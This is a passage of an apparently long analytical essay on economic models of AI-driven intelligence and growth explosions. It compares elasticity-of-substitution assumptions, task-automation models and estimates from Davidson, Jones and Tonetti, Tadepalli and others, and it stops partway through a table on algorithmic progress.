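Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these estimates would cap AI progress at between about 2 and 100 times its present speed, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers. The manufacturing estimate gives a cap of about 6. He considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because so many superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every part of the software and generate much better ideas. He sees far less room for such gains in a washing machine factory. He therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts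 σ between 0.83 and 1.

A sceptic can accept a low ceiling, which Forethought's note mentions as a viable reply. The σ implied by a given ceiling also depends on the weights, which Davidson fixes at 0.5 and regards as less important. A ceiling of at least 30 requires σ above 0.83 with equal weights, above 0.89 if compute's weight is two-thirds, and above only 0.68 if it is 0.20. In the last case, even the manufacturing estimate of 0.7 would pass his test.

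Davidson's calculation also treats the speed of progress as proportional to research effort, so λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, the ceiling on speed is the square root of the ceiling on effort. A 32-fold rise in effort would then make progress less than six times as fast, and someone who thinks AI progress could speed up 30-fold would have to assume a much higher σ.

Davidson's objection to extrapolation is stronger. The studies behind the estimates often cover periods or places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every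 researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six.

Estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ, closer to Cobb-Douglas. Davidson borrows an explanation from Jones (2003). At first, a business cannot make good use of extra labour because its methods suit the old mix of inputs, but over time it invents methods that suit the new one. AI researchers who think quickly might complete this adjustment in days or weeks. In the extreme case, they could replace computers with labour by doing a neural network's calculations themselves, though Davidson acknowledges this would not be feasible in practice.

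The objection weakens the evidence for σ below 1 without providing evidence for σ = 1. Cobb-Douglas is also a CES function, and extrapolating it by several orders of magnitude is no safer. How quickly researchers could adjust is also uncertain, because they may need experiments to find out which new methods work. If so, the shortage of compute would also slow the search for ways around it.

Davidson also questions whether research is limited by its weakest link. Developers might improve AI through small experiments, better experimental design, new sources of data or better software around an existing model, and it is enough for one of these routes to avoid the compute bottleneck. A model would represent this by giving each route its own σ and letting developers move to the most favourable one.

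However, a route that needs little compute may run out of improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can improve by a factor of two at most. They also describe a system that needs two processes, each of which uses compute. Even if one is improved until it uses almost none, the other still uses as much as before, so progress stalls unless AI can improve both.

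Factors other than compute also limit the speed of research. Ho and Whitfill object that under Jones's law, enough researchers would make progress almost instantaneous, although experiments take time and some discoveries have to follow others. They describe an alternative by Philip Trammell that combines A and R in a CES function with σ below 1, so that a sudden surge of research can raise the rate of progress only up to a limit that depends on the current level of A. They add that this form is harder to estimate.

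### What the formula predicts about budgets

The CES function also makes a prediction about how companies spend money. Whitfill and Wu derive it for a company that minimises the cost of a given amount of research. If w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute, the company chooses

E/L = [((1−α)/α) × (w/p)]^σ

Multiplying both sides by p/w gives the ratio of compute spending to wage spending, which varies as (w/p)^(σ−1). Suppose the price of compute falls to a hundredth of its old level while wages stay the same.

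- With σ = 0.5, the company uses 10 times as much compute per researcher, but its spending on compute falls to a tenth relative to wages.
- With Cobb-Douglas, it uses 100 times as much compute per researcher and the ratio of spending does not change.
- With σ = 2, it uses 10,000 times as much compute per researcher and spends 100 times as much on it relative to wages.

If σ is below 1, cheaper chips should have shrunk compute's share of research budgets, but the available figures suggest that it grew. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, while its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. Average pay would have had to rise by more than 50% a year to keep the shares constant. The comparison covers one company over a few years and includes more than research, but it is hard to reconcile with a low σ between labour and raw compute.

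### Better use of each experiment

The budget argument and the ceiling both treat compute as the input to research, but Davidson argues that the real input is the number of experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same compute can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Research labour and the number of experiments therefore both grow during a software explosion, even though the hardware is fixed.

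In the CES function, this means replacing E with AE. AI labour is also proportional to A, and doubling both inputs doubles effort at any σ, so research effort grows in proportion to A. The ceiling disappears, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, even under fixed proportions.

This change requires a new estimate of r, because efficiency gains also let researchers run more experiments in the past. Suppose that A triples each year, that research effort measured with raw compute also triples, and that labour and compute have equal weights. The old estimate of r is then 1. Counting the efficiency gains adds half the growth rate of A to the growth rate of effort, which reduces the estimate to 0.67.

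More generally, if the weights have been constant, the new r is above 1 only when the old r was above 1/α, the same threshold as under Cobb-Douglas with raw compute. Better use of experiments can therefore make an explosion possible when σ is below 1, but the r estimated from historical data has to exceed the higher Cobb-Douglas threshold.

### Near-frontier experiments

A sceptic can reply that small experiments reveal too little about large models. What counts is then the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu turn this idea into a second functional form. With T for the compute that a company uses to train its leading models, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run is

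N = x E/T

and N replaces E in the CES function. The factor x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest run is informative enough, x is 1,000. Algorithmic efficiency drops out of the formula because it raises the effective size of the experiment and of the training run in the same proportion. On fixed hardware with T unchanged, N is therefore fixed, and the explosion conditions are the same as before.

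The two forms differ most when compute and labour grow together. Suppose a company's compute and research labour both grow 1,000-fold, and it divides compute between experiments and training in the same proportions as before. In the ordinary CES function, research effort rises 1,000-fold whatever the value of σ. In the near-frontier version, N does not change, so effort rises only 2-fold with σ = 0.5, 32-fold with Cobb-Douglas and 266-fold with σ = 2, the same as if compute had stayed fixed. With σ below 1, additional researchers eventually add nothing, even though compute grows as fast as labour. The extra compute still makes models more capable through larger training runs, but it does not relieve the bottleneck in research.

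The near-frontier version also reverses the conclusion from budgets, making growing compute budgets evidence for complements rather than substitutes. The price of one experiment is now pT/x, which rises if training runs grow faster than compute becomes cheaper. If the price of compute falls to a hundredth and the largest training run grows 10,000-fold, a near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much. With σ = 0.5 and constant wages, spending on compute then rises tenfold relative to spending on labour. When Whitfill and Wu fitted both versions to the same data from four AI companies, they estimated σ at about 2.6 for raw compute and about 0 for near-frontier experiments.

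Davidson gives two answers in the Forethought note. One is that if near-frontier experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the previous ten years, but it did not. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that period, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell significantly.

Growth in research labour could have offset some of this decline. Suppose that over a decade N halved while research labour grew tenfold. With equal weights and σ = 0.7, research effort would have risen by about 40%. But if A tripled every year, it rose about 59,000-fold over the same decade. Steady progress on that scale from so little extra effort implies an r of about 31, and so a β very close to 0. The near-frontier version can therefore fit the record only if ideas in AI have hardly become harder to find, unlike ideas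 in most of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied.

Davidson's other answer is that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at increasingly large scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research could improve their methods for doing so.

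In the equations, a one-off increase in x doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs, because N is higher but still constant, whereas a continuing rise in x with A does. Suppose N grows as A^η, with η (eta) between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, experiments become the scarcer input, so research effort eventually grows as A^η too, and progress accelerates if ηr is above 1. The near-frontier version with a constant x has η = 0, which rules out an explosion for any β above 0. In Davidson's version, the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as algorithms improve, so η is 1. As before, r has to be estimated from a history of research effort that counts experiments in the same way.

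A developer also has some control over η. It could stop enlarging its models and train systems of the same capability with less and less compute. T would then fall as A rose, and N would grow in proportion to A. The developer could use the compute it saved to run a much larger AI workforce, but this would delay more capable models.

### How far the choice of σ matters

An earlier Forethought report on software explosions used Cobb-Douglas, which Davidson now thinks probably sets σ a little too high. He argues that the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 is small when AI labour grows by one to three orders of magnitude, but large after about five. The numbers below assume equal weights and fixed compute.

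| Labour multiplied by | Research effort, ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | Research effort, ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 316 |

The gap is minor after one order of magnitude but threefold after three orders of magnitude. A modeller who only needs to forecast the first tenfold increase in AI labour can use Cobb-Douglas with little loss of accuracy, if σ is in Davidson's range. A longer forecast needs a range of values for σ on both sides of 1. It also needs separate runs with raw compute and with near-frontier experiments as the input, because a value of σ fitted to one does not apply to the other.

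Davidson puts the chance of a large software explosion at 10–40%. He counts an explosion as large if effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. The range is wide because little is known about σ, even when AI can do every research task. Until AI can do them all, people still do some of the tasks, and human labour can also become a bottleneck.

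## Choosing how automation enters the model

The minimal model adds AI workers to human researchers, L = H + cAK, so enough weak workers can do anything that a few excellent ones can. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A task-based model avoids this implication by dividing the work into many tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all, so extra copies of an AI speed up only the tasks it can do.

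### The automated share as an exponent

Joseph Zeira proposed an early version in 1998. In the form that Aghion and colleagues give it, machines do some tasks, people do the rest, and output is a product of powers of all the tasks. Suppose the tasks form a continuum from 0 to 1 with equal weights, and machines do a share f of them. M is machine labour, measured in worker-equivalents, and L is human labour. If each is spread evenly over its own tasks, research effort is

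R = (M/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

This is a Cobb-Douglas function in which the automated share, f, is the exponent on machine labour, so for any f above 0, effort can grow without limit as machine labour increases.

In an economy that reinvests part of its output in machines, Zeira's model gives long-run growth in output per person of g/(1−f), where g is the growth rate of technology. Growth should double as f goes from one third to two thirds. Aghion and colleagues point out that automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution, yet US growth and the share of income going to capital stayed fairly stable for most of the 20th century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo accounted for this with a model in which people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, while Aghion and colleagues modeled tasks as complements.

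### Automation when tasks are complements

With an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, the same even spreading of labour gives a CES function whose weights depend on f:

R = [f^(1/σ) M^ρ + (1−f)^(1/σ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

If σ is below 1, research effort cannot exceed L × (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)), even with unlimited machine labour. The table shows research effort relative to its level without automation, when machine labour is a million times human labour.

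| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | about 350,000 |
| 99% | 720 | 9,900 | about 920,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

At 50% automation and σ = 0.5, effort rises fourfold. One doubling comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, and the other from the abundant output of the automated tasks. Automating the last 1% of tasks multiplies effort by about 100 with σ = 0.5 and by about 1,400 with σ = 0.3, but adds less than 10% under Cobb-Douglas. A modeller who assumes tasks are complements therefore has to decide whether and when AI will do the last few tasks.

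Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same logic to the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by 50% with σ = 0.5 and by less than 20% with σ = 0.3. These gains are small partly because the calculation keeps every other input in its current use, whereas in the table, workers whose tasks disappear move to the remaining ones.

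Automation can also outpace the supply of machine labour. Each newly automated task draws machine labour from those already automated, and Tadepalli shows that effort stops rising once the automated fraction f exceeds M/(L+M). For example, if AI labour M equals human labour L, automating more than half the tasks doesn't increase effort. A model therefore needs separate rules for f and M.

The complements version can also reconcile automation with steady growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and machine labour keeps pace, the ceiling rises at a constant rate, equal to that fraction divided by 1−σ. With σ at 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 4%. Aghion and colleagues simulate a case of this kind in which capital's share of income levels off at about a third, even though the share of tasks done by people approaches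 zero. A long record of automation without acceleration is therefore compatible with σ below 1. Growth accelerates only if the fraction automated each year rises, and Aghion and colleagues concede that economists know too little about automation to predict how that fraction will change.

### Tying the automated share to compute

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) ranks tasks by the effective training compute an AI needs to do them, so bigger training runs and better algorithms both raise f, the share of tasks AI can do. Inference compute determines M, the amount of work AI does on those tasks. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, links compute to automation in a similar way and treats the share of economic output invested in chips as a choice within the model.

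The rule turns a forecast of compute into a forecast of automation. If the last 80% of cognitive tasks were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute, each tenfold increase would add 20 percentage points to f. With a 100-fold gap, each tenfold increase would add 40 points, and takeoff would take half as long if effective compute grew at the same rate.

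Both models allow full automation at a finite level of compute, so the human bottleneck eventually disappears. They also treat tasks as complements. According to Tadepalli, calibrated models of AI-driven growth, including these two, set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. GATE uses 0.61, with a range that extends to 0.83. The values draw on estimates of substitution between capital and labour in the wider economy, so they have the same extrapolation problem as the estimates for experimental compute.

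### A Cobb-Douglas economy with a 13% threshold

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe a 2026 model that uses Cobb-Douglas and holds the automated share fixed. Its central result is a condition for explosive growth that depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

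A simplified version with round numbers shows how the feedback works. Suppose r is 5 for chips, 1 for AI software and 0.32 for technology in general, and labour earns 60% of income. AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, including research. If the AI workforce grows by 1%, then:

- chips improve by 5f%;
- AI software becomes f% more efficient;
- output rises by about 1.5f% once other capital has adjusted, and the economy can buy that much more computing hardware.

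The workforce is the product of hardware quantity, hardware quality and software efficiency, so these gains enlarge it by a further 7.5f%. Each increase leads to a larger one if 7.5f is above 1, so f must exceed about 13%. Davidson and colleagues report the same threshold for equal automation across all sectors. In the simplified version, automating only hardware and software research reduces the further gain to 6f% and raises the threshold to 17%. Automating only hardware research reduces the gain to 5f% and raises the threshold to 20%.

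Most of the feedback comes from chips because r is much higher there. Davidson and colleagues estimate that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards an explosion as automating a task in the production of final goods (five times in the simplified version). The effect of automation also grows steeply near the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's balanced growth rate, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive.

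Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just past the threshold may take many decades to reach the singularity. They also give an illustrative calculation in which AI does all software research and a small fraction of tasks elsewhere, and the singularity arrives within six years. If r is 1 for software, fully automating software research would be enough to reach the threshold, so even a little automation elsewhere would push the economy past it. The result is sensitive to r, because a lower value for software would require more automation in the other sectors.

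The 13% figure depends heavily on σ. In the CES function with f at 13%, unlimited AI labour raises effort by only a third when σ is 0.5 and by about a fifth when σ is 0.3. At either value of σ, no fixed share below 100% can produce an explosion through AI labour alone.

Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important and acknowledge that Cobb-Douglas rules them out. With bottlenecks, output becomes less elastic with respect to AI workers as their number grows, so growth trails off. They call this effect endogenous dampening. Their extension shows that automating new tasks fast enough can offset it. Whether growth trails off then depends on how fast f approaches 100%, so a threshold for f is no longer enough to determine it.

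### Slow acceleration with weak links

Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is 0.3 and that the automated share of tasks rises over time. Firms can use capital or labour for any task, and they switch to capital when it becomes cheaper for that task. Switching brings no immediate gain, because the two costs are equal at that point, but gains follow as machines improve faster than people.

To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks essential to a sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. Combining these figures with national accounts, they infer that machine productivity at given tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Had automation stopped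 in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

The inference depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the 3.6-point gap would fall to 0.1 points. In their earlier January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key weak link in the results and warned that the numbers would probably change.

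Their model of the future uses goods as the input to research, so automating production also automates research. The new ideas then raise the productivity of machines much more than that of people. They use λ = 1 and β = 3 for the difficulty of finding ideas, based on Bloom and colleagues. One calibration continues the history of private business, and the other makes the whole economy resemble the computer sector, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

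Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, presented newer results in May. The table compares them with the March draft.

| Calibration and result | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private business: income per person in 2060, relative to constant growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Computer sector: economic growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Computer sector: economic growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

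The January draft put the gain by 2060 at 19%. The revisions matter more for the fast calibration than for the slow one. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, also reports the 13% figure for 2040 and gives σ as 0.2 instead of 0.3.

Each calibration has three long-run futures, which differ only in what happens to the last few tasks. In the first, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite at a finite date. In the second, 3% of tasks always need people, so growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the third, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

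With the private-business calibration, these futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Whether full automation is possible therefore hardly affects a forecast for 2060, but it almost entirely determines a forecast for 2200. With the computer-sector calibration, they diverge much sooner. In the March draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

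For the third future, Jones and Tonetti derive a measure of feedback strength, Φ (phi). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. They approximate it with observable quantities:

Φ ≈ (growth of human productivity + x/(1−σ)) / growth of GDP

Here x is the initial rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. For private business, human productivity grows by 0.5%, x is 1.7% and GDP grows by 3%, so Φ is about 1. The exact calculation gives 0.95. For the computer-sector calibration, x is 4% and Φ is about 2.

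The private-business result is very close to the boundary. The feedback was strong enough for an explosion in the January draft but slightly too weak in March, though the projected gain by 2060 fell only from 19% to 13%. By the same approximation, raising σ alone from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase Φ to 1.3. Whether this model counts as explosive is therefore much less certain than its forecast of slow growth over the next few decades.

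Even a Φ of 2 leads to a slow explosion. A single equation with that value and an initial growth rate of 4.2% reaches infinity after about 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years because people still have to do some of the tasks in the meantime.

### Why the two forecasts differ

Davidson and colleagues answer a conditional question about how much automation would make growth explosive. Jones and Tonetti forecast both the path of GDP and the timing of automation. An economy could pass an explosion threshold decades before it reached a singularity, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's fast calibration. Neither result is a forecast of how quickly AI itself will improve.

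The automated shares also measure different things. Davidson and colleagues' 13% threshold covers tasks that workers do today and AI would take over. Jones and Tonetti's 81% includes everything that machines have already taken over from people, such as threshing grain and spray-painting cars. The 81% therefore doesn't mean that the present economy has passed the 13% threshold.

Even if their definitions matched, the two models would give different results because they use different values of σ. As σ approaches 1, the term x/(1−σ) in Jones and Tonetti's formula grows without limit, so any continuing automation makes growth explosive. Setting σ to 0.3 in Davidson and colleagues' model removes the explosion at any fixed automated share. The two models also divide research differently. Davidson and colleagues give chips and AI software their own feedback loops, and their r for chips is far above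 the economy-wide value. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas and represent fast technological progress by making machines everywhere improve at the rate seen in the computer sector.

Forecasters also disagree about the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor accepts Jones's framework but expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers by about 2030. Bottlenecks would remain, but most would involve inputs such as energy rather than human labour, so the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop mattering. On this view, growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor infers the 2030 date from recent progress on cognitive benchmarks and assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, but Bayesian Investor is right that Jones and Tonetti's data are limited, because they end between 2017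 and 2023 and so contain little evidence about recent AI.

A model with σ below 1 can still produce a fast takeoff if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Applying such a model to AI research requires an estimate of how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, because the pace of automation in the whole economy may be a poor guide.

### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

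Tadepalli derives such a condition for a company with fixed numbers of human researchers and a fixed amount of inference compute. The usual law governs algorithmic progress, with β above 0. AI technology then affects research in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of useful work that one unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Tadepalli assumes that both depend on A through constant elasticities:

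1 − f = A^(−μ)

M ∝ A^ν

The first exponent, μ (mu), determines how quickly better technology reduces the human-only share. The second, ν (nu), determines how quickly it expands AI labour on the same hardware. (Tadepalli writes η for this exponent.)

Research effort cannot exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, which eventually grows as A^ν. It also cannot exceed the human bottleneck, L(1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)), which grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, effort grows at the slower of these rates. Substituting each rate into the law of discovery gives the two conditions for an explosion:

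r_E = λν/β > 1

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The model can produce a singularity only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough. If only efficiency does, people become the bottleneck. If only capability does, a nearly fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, and ideas become harder to find faster than effort grows. When both conditions hold, a singularity is possible even though 1 − f never reaches zero at any finite A, so people always do some of the work.

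This differs from the earlier result for experimental compute, where σ below 1 nearly ruled out an explosion because compute stayed scarce. Here human labor is the scarce input, but AI keeps taking over tasks from people, so those who remain can concentrate on a shrinking part of the work.

The level of A has no natural unit, but a modeller can estimate both ratios from growth rates over a period of steady progress:

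r_E = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

r_C = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

Choosing data that match Tadepalli's definitions takes some care. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, even if most people would call it more capable. Capability increases only when AI can do a task it could not do before.

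### From time horizons to an automated share

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks showing how much of each one AI has automated. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but has released only aggregate figures. Tadepalli therefore estimates the rate of change from time horizons.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do all research tasks shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the fraction of working hours that people would spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

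The calculation also needs a distribution of task lengths. Tadepalli assumes that this distribution has a Pareto tail, so beyond some length the share of work in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then leaves a fraction 2^(−k) of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from 96 tasks that METR timed with skilled professionals, so each doubling automates about 60% of that work.

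The growth rates below are continuous rates, so 0.69 a year means a doubling every year.

1. METR's horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 a year.
2. An outside estimate attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to algorithms and the rest to more training compute. Holding compute fixed leaves 0.89.
3. Multiplying by k gives 1.16, the rate at which software progress shrinks the human-only share.
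4. Research staff at AI companies have grown at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. With σ = 0.61, the denominator is 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.34.

Tadepalli obtains capability returns (r_C) of 3.45 using unrounded inputs. Efficiency has grown at an estimated 0.92 a year, so r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Both conditions hold, but efficiency only just meets its threshold.

The Pareto step is questionable because it implies automation that seems too fast for real research. At a rate of 1.16, software progress alone removes about 69% of the human-only work each year. Including growth in training compute raises the figure to 92%, which would leave less than 1% of the initial human-only research after two years. METR's tasks have to be short enough for professionals to complete and clear enough to score, so they probably underrepresent projects that take months, which would make k too high.

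There is a lot of room for error, however. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the capability condition holds if k is above about 0.38, which means software progress has to remove at least 28% of the remaining human-only work each year. Using Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 instead of 0.61 would still leave r_C at about 1.9. Tadepalli's result differs from theirs mainly because it assumes much faster automation. Their human share of tasks shrinks by 1.7% a year in private business, whereas Tadepalli's shrinks by 69% a year in AI research, even without additional compute.

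### The uncertainty about efficiency

Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for six inputs to see how often both conditions hold.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for r_C and 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E. The median r_C is 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their baseline values than above them. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence and on the model's equations being correct.

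A sensitivity analysis then measures how much of the variation in the yes-or-no outcome would disappear, on average, if one input were known exactly. Efficiency progress accounts for 45%, the growth of research staff for 11%, and k and σ for 2% each. Knowing all five inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24%, and the remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and those inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

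Tadepalli's efficiency estimate combines four sources. The main one uses the falling price of running open-weight models to estimate the yearly drop in inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After hardware improvements are removed, it gives a 3.2-fold efficiency gain per year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The other three measure training efficiency, which is less relevant to the number of AI workers a company can run. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The inference data also run only from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staffing data start in late 2022.

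The finding that σ contributes little applies only to this model, where σ affects just the capability condition, which usually holds by a wide margin. σ here also measures substitution between research tasks, and its range of 0 to 0.83 excludes Cobb-Douglas. The result is therefore no reason to ignore σ between labour and experimental compute, which Tadepalli leaves out of the model.

That omission could reverse the baseline result. Suppose research effort is a Cobb-Douglas combination of labour and experimental compute with equal weights, and that experimental compute has grown 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's spending on compute has. Research effort would then have grown at about 1.08 a year instead of 0.86, which reduces r_E from 1.07 to 0.85. If experimental compute is fixed during the takeoff, the threshold for an explosion also rises from 1 to 2. Efficiency would have to improve more than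 twice as fast as Tadepalli's estimate to sustain an explosion.

Tadepalli's equations also exclude full automation. They represent superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as greater efficiency, although such skill is prominent in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. If AI took over every research task, the capability condition would no longer apply, but the efficiency condition still would, and it holds in 56% of the draws. Full automation would therefore remove the human bottleneck in this model without making an explosion much more likely, because the supply of AI labour would still have to grow faster than ideas become harder to find.

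## Choosing the measure of progress, the time step and the upper limit

Every takeoff model also needs a unit for A, a rule for how time advances, and an assumption about how far software can improve. Modellers often make these choices without comment, but any of them can determine whether a model produces an explosion and how large it is.

### Rescaling A

Because A has no natural unit, a modeller could equally well measure progress by a power of it. Let B = A^m, where m is any positive number. B grows m times as fast as A, and substituting it into the law of discovery gives

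growth rate of B = mδ R^λ B^(−β/m)

λ stays the same, but β becomes β/m and r becomes mr. Suppose A has λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, so r is 1. For the same history, A² has β = 0.25 and r = 2, while the square root of A has β = 1 and r = 0.5.

An estimate of r can therefore be interpreted only once the modeller has fixed how AI labour depends on the measure. Suppose AI labour grows as the measure raised to a power θ. If compute is fixed and research effort consists only of AI labour, progress accelerates when rθ is above 1. Switching from A to A² doubles r and halves θ, so the product doesn't change. The familiar condition r > 1 applies when θ = 1, so that doubling A doubles the AI workforce. Cunningham and colleagues note that their capability scale is arbitrary in the same way, since rescaling it changes individual elasticities but not their product around the loop.

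The choice of unit can move r across the threshold. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. To make θ equal 1, they count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Doubling training efficiency also lets a company train a more capable model, and they value that doubling at two doublings of the workforce, which raises r to 2.8. If they count only the lower cost of running a model, r falls to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models only two to four times cheaper to run. The higher figure depends on how much a smarter researcher is worth compared with an extra one. They estimate this from toy machine-learning experiments,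 which suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

A modeller must also decide which measure of performance to hold fixed when measuring efficiency. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A value of A based on loss therefore omits much of what makes a model useful as a researcher. Davidson and Houlden raise their r from 2.8 to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining.

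Some changes of measure alter the shape of the curve as well as its parameters. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Ord's example is chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether growth is faster than exponential can therefore depend on the measure, but two measures give the same date for a singularity if each grows without bound whenever the other does.

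Some measures fail that test. If a system's average time between failures becomes infinite, its reliability has only reached 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. It could become infinite for a system that completes every task of the kind METR tests but still lacks creativity or the ability to keep learning. A singularity in time horizons would not imply one in the size of the AI workforce.

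### Algorithms that need scale

Modellers usually infer A from the growth in capability that training compute, T, does not explain, much as economists infer productivity. Cunningham and colleagues write the usual assumption as

capability = A × T

In an appendix, they compare it with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the company trains with more compute. The table starts from A = T = 1.

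| Change | Capability with A × T | Capability with min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| A and T both rise tenfold | 100 | 100 |
| A rises 1,000-fold, T stays fixed | 1,000 | 1 |
| A rises 1,000-fold, T rises tenfold | 10,000 | 100 |

The two equations give the same results for a past in which algorithms and compute improved together, but opposite predictions for a takeoff on fixed hardware. In the second equation, the feedback loop stops because better algorithms no longer produce better AI.

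Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the evidence for this alternative in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Together, the improvements reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 relative to an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7.

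Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated this trend to the compute used in 2023 and combined the result with estimates for other innovations.

| Source of gain, 2012–2023 | Reduction in compute needed at 2023 scale |
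|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
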